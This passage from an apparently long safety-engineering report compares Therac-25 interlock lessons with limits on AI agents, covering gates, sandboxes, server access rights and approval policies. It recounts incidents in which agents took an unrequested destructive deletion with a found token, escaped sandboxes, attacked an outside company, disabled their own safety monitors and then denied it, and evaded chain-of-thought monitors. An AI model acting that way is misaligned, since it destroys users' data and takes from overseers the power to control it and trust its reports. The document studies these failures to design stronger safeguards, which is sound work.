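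His repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that must release each action just before it takes effect. It holds actions awaiting a decision and blocks rejected actions, repeats, and everything from a cancelled run. It added about a millisecond per action on τ-bench.

In this experiment, only the 215 runs that leaked without SoundGate tested it. By the 3/T bound, they rule out failure rates above about 1.4 percent. A machine-checked proof about a model of SoundGate's core is stronger evidence. Khan then compared that model with the real program on 12 million operations and found no differences. This is a step towards the verified enforcement that Michael and Roesner found missing, though Khan does not claim to have proved the program itself correct.

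SoundGate also depends on complete mediation. If a developer forgets to connect one tool to it, that tool acts without asking.

### Operating-system sandboxes

An operating-system sandbox restricts the files, network connections and other resources that a program can use. The kernel enforces these restrictions whatever code the agent writes or runs.

Khan used sandboxes to deal with forgotten tools. In one version, the tools ran on a private network from which they could reach only SoundGate. In another, the kernel refused connections to any other address. He also tested a filter on three routes that don't use the network: writing files, local connections between programs, and shared memory. A test tool escaped by all three routes until the filter was added, which blocked them all. A forgotten tool now produces an error on its first use, so the failure is no longer dangerous.

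A sandbox shares the computer and its kernel with the agent, and a wrong setting can remove the protection without warning. A sandbox also can't distinguish good uses of a permitted channel from bad ones. If an agent needs to contact a database server, a sandbox that lets its queries through will usually let a deletion through as well.

### Separating reasoning from execution

Fokou's proposal, Parallax, enforces limits at several points. The model runs in an agent process, which can contact only the model provider and a second process called the engine. The model can propose actions, but only the engine can carry them out. At start-up, the agent process attempts several forbidden actions, such as writing a file, and the system does not start if any of them succeeds.

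The engine examines each proposed action in up to four ways:

- *Fixed rules* allow or forbid an action according to its type and target.
- *A pattern matcher and a small trained classifier* look for signs of attack, and either can block the action.
- *A second language model* judges unclear cases. It sees the action but not the conversation, so planted text in the conversation cannot reach it directly.
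- *A person* decides when the model cannot. If nobody answers within five minutes, the engine refuses.

The engine also blocks the action if any check crashes. Before destructive actions, it saves a copy of whatever the action would change.

Fokou assumed that an attacker fully controlled the model, so he tested the engine by bypassing the model and sending 280 harmful tool calls straight to the engine. The test did not rely on the model's training to refuse harmful requests, just as AECL's 1988 analysis did not rely on software for safety.

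| Setting | Attacks blocked | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 | 0 of 50 |
| Maximum security | 280 of 280 | 18 of 50 |

All three misses were errors by the second model. It approved a deletion in a temporary folder, a message to a plausible-looking web address, and a command that displays a computer's settings, which can include passwords. Because the conversation was hidden from it, it had too little context to recognise these as attacks.

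The maximum security setting would be hard to work with. If each legitimate action has a 36 percent chance of being wrongly blocked, a ten-action task would finish without a wrongful block only about once in 87 attempts. The default setting wrongly blocked none of 50 actions, but with so few actions its true rate could still be up to 6 percent.

The figure of 277 probably also overstates how well Parallax works. The first version of the rules missed password files, system files and some of Parallax's own files. Fokou then added rules and 17 attack patterns, and reported the results for the improved version. He wrote the tests himself, and an attacker would look for cases they don't cover.

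Parallax is a clear improvement on written instructions because a compromised model has no direct way to act. But its protection is still a software limit that depends entirely on the engine, and Fokou acknowledges that the engine does not inspect the scripts it runs.

### Servers and physical limits

Server-side access rights are enforced by the system that receives the agent's request. A database server can let a login read records but not delete them, and it will refuse a deletion even if the model, the harness and the sandbox have all failed. The usual weakness is the credential, because companies often give programs more rights than they need, and an agent that finds a more powerful credential can use it instead.

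Physical limits do not depend on a credential or on the agent's computer. No command can erase a backup on an unplugged disk. An agent can still delete the original, but the backup limits the loss to whatever changed since the last copy. A physical interlock can prevent the harmful action itself, as the Therac-20's protective circuits did.

### Agents that operate laboratory instruments

Scientists have begun connecting agents to laboratory machines that already had their own protection. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) had an agent operate a sputtering system by writing the recipes that control it. The system coats a surface with extremely thin layers of material inside a vacuum chamber.

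The agent had 17 tools at three levels of access: reading the machine's state, running recipes, and operating devices directly. The machine's control application enforces the limits, outside the agent's own software. Each access key has a level, which a setting for the whole installation can lower, and the application checks every command against that level. An agent with a read-only key cannot start a recipe, whatever its model outputs.

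The application also applies the machine's interlocks to every command, whether from the agent or from an operator's panel. Penkov and colleagues call these hardware interlocks, but the application's code enforces them, so in this report's terms they are software limits. The vacuum system is more strongly separated because a PLC runs it, and the computer that receives the agent's commands can read the system's state but cannot command it.

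Nobody has deliberately tried to defeat these protections, and they cover only part of what can go wrong. Operators enforce the limits on how quickly the power may rise and how long a run may last. The interlocks also do not detect defects in the product. The first scored mirror missed its target layer thickness by 20 percent, and the agent needed two rounds of measurements to bring the error below 1 percent.

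Even when an interlock works correctly, an agent can be wrong about the machine's state. The control application reports success as soon as it accepts a command, and if an interlock then blocks the command, the refusal appears only in an event log. In one case the application silently discarded a badly formed command, leaving a power supply off when the caller had reason to think it was on. An abort command also returns long before the machine is safe, because a full shutdown takes about 30 seconds. The agent therefore has to check the machine's state after every command.

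"Do not rely on the agent to enforce physical safety boundaries", write Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, guidance from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. They want the boundaries enforced in the firmware, the program built into a device, or in the library that controls the device. If neither has these limits, the developers of the agent's tools must add them.

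They also recommend several limits on how an agent uses an instrument:

- Operators should be able to take over immediately.
- The agent should have access only to approved kinds of command, at a limited rate.
- A tool should reject further commands while its instrument is busy, because parallel calls can have unpredictable effects on real equipment.
- A person should approve any action that the agent cannot undo.
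- A remembered approval should never stand in for the actual record of authorisation.

Du and colleagues base their advice on experience with agents at Argonne's X-ray facility, but they give no failure rates. Most of the limits they recommend are also software. The main benefit of these limits is that they are enforced where the agent's mistakes cannot change them.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion of its customer data to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened:

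1. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It came across a credential that did not match.
2. To fix this, it set out to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an API token, a secret string that lets a program send commands to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
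4. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also allowed the deletion of volumes.
5. The agent sent one request, and Railway's server deleted the volume holding the live customer data. It took nine seconds.

Railway also kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* later reported that Crane and Railway both said the data had been recovered.

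When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the rules it had broken. The model could state the rules, but a model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused its earlier output. One rule it quoted prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git manages versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover a storage volume.

Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's account. Together, the two accounts show how each enforcement point performed:

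| Enforcement point | What was there | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Cursor's rules and PocketOS's own project rules | The agent broke them |
| Trained refusal | The safety training of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model did not refuse |
| A second model as judge | None in either account | Nothing reviewed the request |
| Harness rules | Cursor's documentation described guardrails against destructive commands | They did not stop the request |
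| Operating-system sandbox | Nothing that kept the agent from the token or from Railway's server | The agent reached both |
| Server-side access rights | A token with full rights to the account | The server accepted the request |
| Physical limits | Backups in the same volume, and off-site copies that Railway kept for disasters | The deletion removed PocketOS's access to its recent backups |

Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered tokens for a single project or environment, but the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. A token restricted in this way might not have prevented the deletion. If PocketOS used it to manage the domains of its live service, the token would have needed access to the live environment, and the server would also have had to distinguish managing domains from deleting volumes, as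 Crane now demands.

A delay on deletion is the missing limit that would most clearly have held. When someone deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the user could cancel. An earlier post by Abdelwahab describes the program that did this. But the agent sent its deletion request directly to Railway's server, where such requests took effect at once. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have left plenty of time to cancel. The delay would have worked whatever the agent's model produced and whatever rights the token had, as long as the token could not be used to skip it. Railway has since applied the delay to direct requests and to the deletion of backups.

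A nightly backup outside Railway, beyond the reach of any credential on the agent's computer, would have limited PocketOS's loss to about a day of data instead of three months, though the agent could still have deleted the live data. Crane also wants destructive requests to require a confirmation that an agent cannot supply. An agent can type the word "delete", so the confirmation would have to reach a person through a separate channel, such as a phone that the agent cannot use.

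## Which Therac-25 lessons hold for AI agents

At PocketOS, as at Tyler and Yakima, no independent limit stopped a wrong command from causing harm. But similar accidents can have different causes. The Therac-25 had one dangerous output, a beam that was safe when off, and its program did only what a programmer had written. AI agents have many outputs, can't always stop safely, and work out their own steps towards a goal. Each lesson from the Therac-25 depends on facts about the machine and its makers, so it applies only where those facts also hold for agents.

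### What developers disclosed in 2026

The nearest thing to an accident record for agents is a set of disclosures that AI developers and testers published in 2026. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*, an overview from November, includes these:

- In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test.
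- Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models acted on real outside systems during tests.
- In August, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI tended to deceive people in order to get results.
- On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly, though it never ran them.

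OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September, the first under a new disclosure framework, as Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. In October it disclosed that two coding agents had weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour. One of them then denied doing so, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*.

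Nobody knows the total number of AI agent incidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of which involve both overreach and deception. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, or about 340 in total, so it must use a much lower threshold than METR. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleges that the company admitted to more than 80 losses of control after publishing only 27. No court has tested the allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

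Many of these incidents happened in tests, and OpenAI said the main model in the July attack was running with reduced safeguards. The disclosures are therefore poor evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, but better evidence of what an agent may do when a limit has a gap.

### A good record built behind a limit

The Therac-20's safe record made its software look trustworthy, but much of that safety came from the protective circuits around the software. Nobody examined the cases where those circuits intervened, and later operators used the software differently from earlier ones.

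Suppose a company has run an agent for a year with a person approving every sensitive call. It has seen no harm and wants to drop the approvals. The year without harm is evidence only about the agent working with an approver.

The company can learn more about what its limit stopped, though, because a harness can log each refused call in full, whereas a blown fuse showed only that something had happened. If the agent completed 10,000 tasks and the approver rejected 12 harmful calls, those 12 calls would have gone through without approvals. If the approver rejected none, and would have noticed every harmful call, the 3/T bound puts the rate of harmful calls below about 3 per 10,000 tasks. An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day could still make a harmful call every three or four days.

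Companies keep connecting agents to new tools, so future use will probably differ from past use. According to an article published by O'Reilly, each uneventful day makes the next risky connection feel safer. Warnings can also fail to change anything, as with the fuses in Chicago. OpenAI said in a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that, before the July attack, it had seen early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways.

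So the lesson holds for agents. But with the logs, a company can take one smaller step that the Therac-20's owners could not have taken. Once it has read every refusal, it could drop approvals for kinds of call that have never needed one and that it can undo, and keep them for everything else. This is an inference from comparing the two kinds of limit, not a tested policy.

### One harness, several models

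The Tyler fault appeared when the operator's behavior changed. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) reproduces this with a simplified mathematical model of the Therac-25. The modeled machine is safe as long as the operator chooses a mode, confirms it and then fires the beam. The analysis adds departures from this routine without changing the program. The machine stays safe under seven of them, including repeated presses of the enter key, but becomes unsafe when the operator selects the mode again.

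In an agent, the AI model takes the operator's place, and developers replace the model every few months. In Khan's approval tests, the same harness had a leak rate of 44 percent with GPT-4o and never leaked with DeepSeek-chat. A developer who had tested only DeepSeek-chat could have estimated the leak rate at below 1 percent, and that estimate would have been wrong after a switch to GPT-4o.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes the document OpenAI published with those two models. Both were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. A monitor that performed well on GPT-6 Astra therefore needs fresh tests before anyone relies on it for GPT-6.2 Astra.

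The lesson is much weaker for a limit that does not depend on the model's behaviour. O'Reilly gives the example of a purchasing agent whose harness refuses any invoice above $50,000. If someone has verified that rule for every possible amount, the proof covers any amount a new model sends, though the model might still find a way to pay that bypasses the rule. After changing models, a developer needs to retest every check that interprets text or depends on timing. For verified rules, it should be enough to confirm that every route still passes through them.

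### No credit for checking itself

AECL's no-credit rule assumed that one fault might both cause an error and disable the check on it. That is just as plausible for a model that reviews its own work, since the review relies on the same training and usually the same text. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful call in one of every 1,000 tasks and catches 90% of those calls itself. An analyst who credits the self-check expects one harmful call to get through in every 10,000 tasks. An analyst who doesn't credit it has to plan external safeguards for one in every 1,000.

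OpenAI's October disclosure describes something that did not happen on the Therac-25, where faults disabled checks by accident. In both cases OpenAI disclosed, the agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A safety analyst therefore cannot count anything the agent can edit as a safeguard, even if it runs as a separate program. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) uses the word "interlock" for the gate on an agent that can update itself, and argues that a gate the agent can loosen or delete is not a safety mechanism.

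Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, builds a version of the no-credit rule into what he calls a runtime assurance contract. The contract is a written policy for one high-risk task. It sets out what the agent may do, which components may do each part of the work, what evidence they must leave, and which people review the result and by when. It also contains a set of *hard gates*, conditions that must hold before the agent acts. Each gate returns pass, fail or unknown. If g is 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else, then

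permission to act = g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ,

so a single failed or unknown gate blocks the action, however good the other results are. In his example, an agent prepares a medication order. If the patient's medication list is out of date, the agent must fetch a new one. A clinician must then approve the order within a time limit, and if no qualified clinician is free, the order waits.

Five rules follow from the contract:

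- An AI component cannot authorise a consequential action or change its own limits.
- A failed or unknown gate blocks the action.
- Low confidence may reduce what the agent is free to do, but high confidence never removes a check.
- If a required reviewer is missing, unqualified or late, the system waits or stops, and never approves automatically.
- A missing record counts as a failure when it happens, and not as paperwork to finish later.

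The rule about confidence usefully refines AECL's approach. It lets a model's doubts about its own work stop an action, because an unnecessary stop only wastes time, but it doesn't let the model's assurances start one.

Approvals also have to expire when circumstances change. Zabolotnii wrote 18 short scenarios to test this. The full contract gave the intended result in all 18. A version that accepted old approvals after the context or the rules had changed got 13 right, and one that assumed a reviewer was always available got 16. These results check the design's consistency on scenarios its author chose. In another test, a conventional system with the same features matched the contract on all 72 decisions, so any system with those features should get the same benefit.

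AECL's rule can also go too far if applied to all software. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which extends Sha's architecture, proves that a safety layer can use information from a machine learning component without losing its guarantee, if the component is independent of the function the layer is checking. Credit therefore depends on independence, which would be very hard to show for two language models that read the same text.

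### Repairs that leave the next fault in place

AECL's repair of the race condition at Tyler did not fix the counter bug at Yakima. Zabolotnii's experiment measures the same effect in a coding agent's permission layer.

Zabolotnii tested the gates on 174 file changes. Of these, 87 contained a violation, such as a write outside the permitted folders, a hidden password or a disabled test, and the other 87 were harmless changes of the same kinds. On the first run the gates let through 7 of the violations. He then improved one gate with general rules instead of a patch for each case, and on the next run the gates let through no violations.

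An AI model from another company then wrote 124 new cases. It had access to the policy but not to the gates or the earlier cases. This time the gates let through 35 of 79 violations. Two of these came from a flaw in the test setup, eleven were obviously fake passwords that the gates ignore by design, and six were outside the gates' stated scope. That left 16 real misses out of 62 violations, or 26 percent.

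The 3/T bound would have put the miss rate below about 3.4 percent after the 87 clean results, but it was not valid because those cases had shaped the repairs and so did not represent new ones. The 26 percent is not a rate for real attacks either, since a model invented the cases behind it, but it is a reason to be wary of any gate whose developers report a perfect score on their own tests.

OpenAI's disclosures fit the same pattern. According to OpenAI's account of the July incident, its security team opened an investigation on 5 July and closed a known weakness. The agents broke into Hugging Face six days later. According to California's complaint, another agent left its sandbox on 20 September, after the company had introduced what it called security hardening. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, a post on the blog thezvi, argues that developers can succeed if they use each incident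 to find the underlying problem, but are "sitting on a time bomb" if they patch one marginal issue after another.

Repairs are still worth making, and a gate with a dozen rules may be small enough for someone to find every fault. A limit that works without a list of faults is better. AECL's single-pulse shutdown cut the beam after any dangerous pulse, whatever the cause. Similarly, if a harness refuses every action not expressly permitted, an omission by its author blocks a harmless action instead of allowing a harmful one.

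### Records the agent cannot write

The Therac-25's ion chambers were least accurate during an overdose, when the operator most needed them. The lesson is that a record should not share a cause of failure with whatever it monitors. Most users of agents break this rule because the record they read is the agent's own summary. In October an agent removed a monitor and told its programmer that it had not. An agent's false report is also harder to predict than the wrong reading of a saturated ion chamber, which has a physical cause.

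A checker that is separate from the agent is still inadequate if it reads bad data. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) tested this on simulated decisions about electricity grids with many small power sources. AI agents proposed limits for grid equipment, and a separate program could check each proposal using eight meter readings and one small test signal that it sent itself. In one mode the agents could choose whether to use the checker, and in the other the grid accepted only proposals the checker had approved.

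Making the check compulsory changed little. Claude Haiku set unsafe limits in 10 of 164 cases in one mode and 12 in the other, and Claude Sonnet in 11 and 14. These differences could easily be chance. The agents already used the checker almost every time, and it had approved nearly all the unsafe limits, mostly because the grid's records gave the wrong electrical phase for some connections. Better evidence helped far more. Doubling the strength of a small test signal reduced the number of unsafe sets of limits among those the checker approved from 44 of 135 to 1 of 119.

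Agents' behaviour has also come to light mostly through independent records. The Next Web reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had found their agents' breakouts through manual audits and outside researchers, never through automated detection. Anthropic found its incidents by auditing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's first disclosure. The September episode seems to be an exception. According to the complaint, OpenAI noticed it within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours until people intervened. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for its customers, describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously. The monitor can stop a conversation but may miss problems, so it doesn't provide the protection of an interlock.

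The companies also control what the public learns. Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, examined 59 publicly reported incidents. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time to disclosure was 70 days and that only 24 percent of the incidents came with a full root cause. AECL's users were in a similar position when the company told them that it knew of no other accidents.

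Remedies exist for both single tasks and whole companies. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* proposes that no task count as complete until the record contains specific, checkable items chosen in advance. A log on a server that the agent can't reach would supply them, and it costs far less than an extra ion chamber. At the company level, OpenAI has agreed to give four outside evaluators access to its models and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is an improvement, though OpenAI still decides what the evaluators can see.

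### An agent that looks for the gap

The Therac-25's counter skipped its check on one pass in 256, and an operator could only hit that pass by luck. An agent pursuing a goal may try again after each refusal. If each attempt has a 1 in 256 chance of getting through, the agent has a 63 percent chance of succeeding within 256 attempts and a 98 percent chance within 1,000. If it works out when the gap opens, it needs only one attempt. A failure rate measured on random demands is then almost meaningless, because the agent chooses when to try.

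A proof covers every input, so it holds whether an input arrives by chance or after a search. Security engineers designed the first kernels on the assumption that hostile programs would look for gaps. O'Reilly argues that a limit should check something with a definite answer, such as whether a payment exceeds $50,000, because attackers can disguise a harmful instruction in endless ways.

Designers can also make it harder for an agent to search for gaps. If a harness stops the agent after three refusals and calls a person, the chance of getting through that same gap falls to about 1 percent. This helps only if the gap opens at random and the agent cannot reset the count. Because agents can search, designers cannot rely on luck. Verified limits remain about as strong as they were, though a proof still does not cover a route that its writers forgot.

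### Harm without a dose

A Therac-25 overdose was an excess of one physical quantity, which a circuit could measure without knowing anything about the patient. No instrument measures how harmful an agent's email is. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a survey that includes attacks in which an agent does harm using only its legitimate permissions, so each action looks normal.

Without a single measure, developers are tempted to combine several weak signals into a score. Zabolotnii cites an example from one vendor's documentation that adds three warning signals with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and quarantines a message when the total reaches 0.6. If the system is 85 percent sure that a message asks for a password, the signal adds only 0.45 × 0.85 = 0.38, and the message goes through. In his tests, this scoring rule allowed 56 of 63 actions it should have blocked.

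If each signal is either present or absent, the threshold must be no higher than the smallest weight, here 0.25, for the score to block every action with a warning. Any one signal is then enough to block an action, so the score works exactly like a set of separate gates. With a higher threshold, a good result on one measure can offset a bad result on another. No threshold helps with harm that none of the signals detects.

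Many digital harms can be measured, for example by the amount of a payment, the number of records deleted or the number of people who receive a message. O'Reilly recommends fixed limits on these quantities. For decisions that cannot be measured this way, such as whether an email is a fraud, it recommends limiting the consequences by making actions reversible and sending the serious ones to a person.

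Physical and software limits can both cap the size of a harm more easily than they can detect a mistake. The program in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) sits between an AI agent and equipment for trapping ions. It enforces limits such as the maximum radio power, but does not check whether the experiment makes sense. The Therac-25's single-pulse shutdown would likewise have allowed a correct dose to the wrong patient.

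### When stopping does harm

AECL could turn the beam off at any moment, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system may leave both the old and new systems unusable. Zabolotnii accepts that blocking by default can do harm through delayed care, denied service or downtime, but he did not measure these harms.

Designers can often rearrange work so that stopping partway is safe. Databases have long done this with *transactions*, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. If a program stops after taking money from one account and before adding it to another, the database cancels the first change. An agent can work similarly, preparing everything on a copy and leaving the one irreversible step until last.

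Some services cannot pause, so their designers need a fallback that does not use AI. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study, proposes a duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to keep up a minimum service while an AI system is out of action, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. It recommends an isolated copy that would survive if both the AI system and the mechanism for stopping it failed. In Sha's Simplex architecture, the fallback must also be able to take over from whatever state the agent has reached.

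Stopping a system can be dangerous, so the stop should be designed carefully rather than left out. *The Law of Stop* notes that nothing stopped the system in four of five documented harms.

### Routes around the gate

Every Therac-25 beam had to pass the turntable, so one interlock there could protect every patient. An AI agent can often reach the same result through a dedicated tool, a general command line, a web browser or a script it writes. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares today's agents with software from before operating systems existed. The agents' add-on packages each access files and networks in their own way, and a malicious package can replace a trusted tool, so the harness has no single point where it can check everything.

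The best reply is to look for the chokepoint at the destination. For example, a bank's server approves or rejects a payment request however the agent puts it together. Du and colleagues apply the idea to scientific instruments, where agents, control panels and scripts can all issue commands. They recommend one shared lock at the point closest to the instrument that all these commands pass through. In the sputtering system that Penkov and colleagues describe, the agent and the operators' panels already share such a point.

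A company can also reduce the number of routes by removing standing credentials. In O'Reilly's proposal, the agent has no dangerous rights of its own. It requests narrow permission for each action, and the credential exists only while that action runs. With this design, the PocketOS agent would have had no powerful token to find. O'Reilly adds that this controls what an agent may reach, but any code the agent writes and runs still needs a sandbox.

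Few digital actions pass through a physical chokepoint by default, but most harmful ones pass through some point the agent does not control. An owner who cannot identify that point for a given harm has no reliable place to put a limit.

### Limits that an AI wrote

The Therac-25 could not write its own interlocks, but coding agents now write and install the software that monitors agents. OpenAI has seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. If the same model both acts and writes the gate on its actions, one misunderstanding could shape both the harmful action and the rule meant to stop it, which would be a common cause failure.

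The evidence that this happens is suggestive at most. An AI coding assistant from Anthropic wrote the original implementation of Zabolotnii's experiment, some of its test cases and the tests of the gates' rules. An OpenAI model wrote the cases that exposed the gaps. But that model had also not seen the gates, and a person who hadn't seen them might have found the same faults. Nobody has measured how often a model's errors as an agent coincide with its errors as the author of a gate. Nogueira and colleagues found that voting helps less when all the programs come from one model, which makes some overlap likely.

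Having people write the code would not prevent shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson's students made them too, and AECL's single programmer wrote both the controls and the checks. A computer can also check a proof that a program meets its specification, whoever wrote the program, so the specification is then the part to protect. An AI can write the gate's code with much less risk if a person decides what the gate must prevent and a different source writes the tests. Someone also has to make sure that agents can't change the gate once it is running.

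### Physical, or independent and verified?

Engineers who accept all five lessons can still disagree about what kind of limit an agent needs. Some want a physical limit, because software cannot override a physical switch. After the second accident at Yakima, the FDA refused to accept any further repair that changed only the software. The capabilities of new models strengthen this position. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol at "Critical", its highest level, for cybersecurity, so a software barrier around them has to withstand a skilled attacker.

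The other side replies that independence prevents accidents, and that a physical barrier is only one way to get it. IEC 61508 permits safety functions in software. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) uses a functional safety scheme that grades AI by how closely it is involved in safety. At the lowest level, D, designers have separated the AI so that it cannot affect the safety function. In the framework's own design, a conventional controller can shut the plant down, and the AI only gives the operators information. Existing safety methods are enough for such a plant, whether the controller uses relays or code.

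They disagree mainly about whether anyone can show that an agent cannot reach or influence the limit. This is easy to show for a relay. For software on the agent's own computer, it takes a verified kernel, a correct configuration and credentials that the agent can't find. A small program on a separate machine, to which the agent can only send requests, falls in between. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions became this kind of limit once it covered direct requests as well. It is a software limit, but it has much of the independence of a hardware interlock.

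Different harms favour different answers. No standard sets out this division, which is an inference from the cases above:

| Kind of harm | Better limit | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Injury from a beam, motor or heater | Hardware interlock | One quantity measures the danger, off is safe, and an injury is permanent |
| Loss of the last copy of data | Physical separation, such as an unplugged disk | No command can reach it, and it costs little |
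| Escape of a model with strong hacking skills from a test | Physical separation from outside networks | Software barriers are what the model is good at defeating |
| Wrong payments, deletions or mass emails | Independent software on another machine | Harmful and useful actions use the same cable, and only a program can tell them apart |
| Interruption of an essential service | Independent software, with a manual fallback | Cutting the power would cause the harm |
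| A bad judgement within the agent's permissions | Neither | No rule recognises it, so the owner has to make actions reversible and have people review the serious ones |

For payments and other digital work, requiring a physical interlock would mean giving up the agent, because a switch that blocks wrong transfers also blocks right ones. But people who favour software often describe a limit that hardly anyone has built. None of the systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed had a proof of its enforcement code, and software gates that scored perfectly on their author's own tests missed a quarter of the violations in a blind test. Until someone has verified such a gate, its owner should treat it as a way to reduce harm and not count on it to prevent a disaster.

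Owners can also make some harms easier to reverse or stop. An offline backup makes most deletions reversible, and a delay before payments go out gives people time to cancel them. Either change leaves the software limit with much less harm to prevent.
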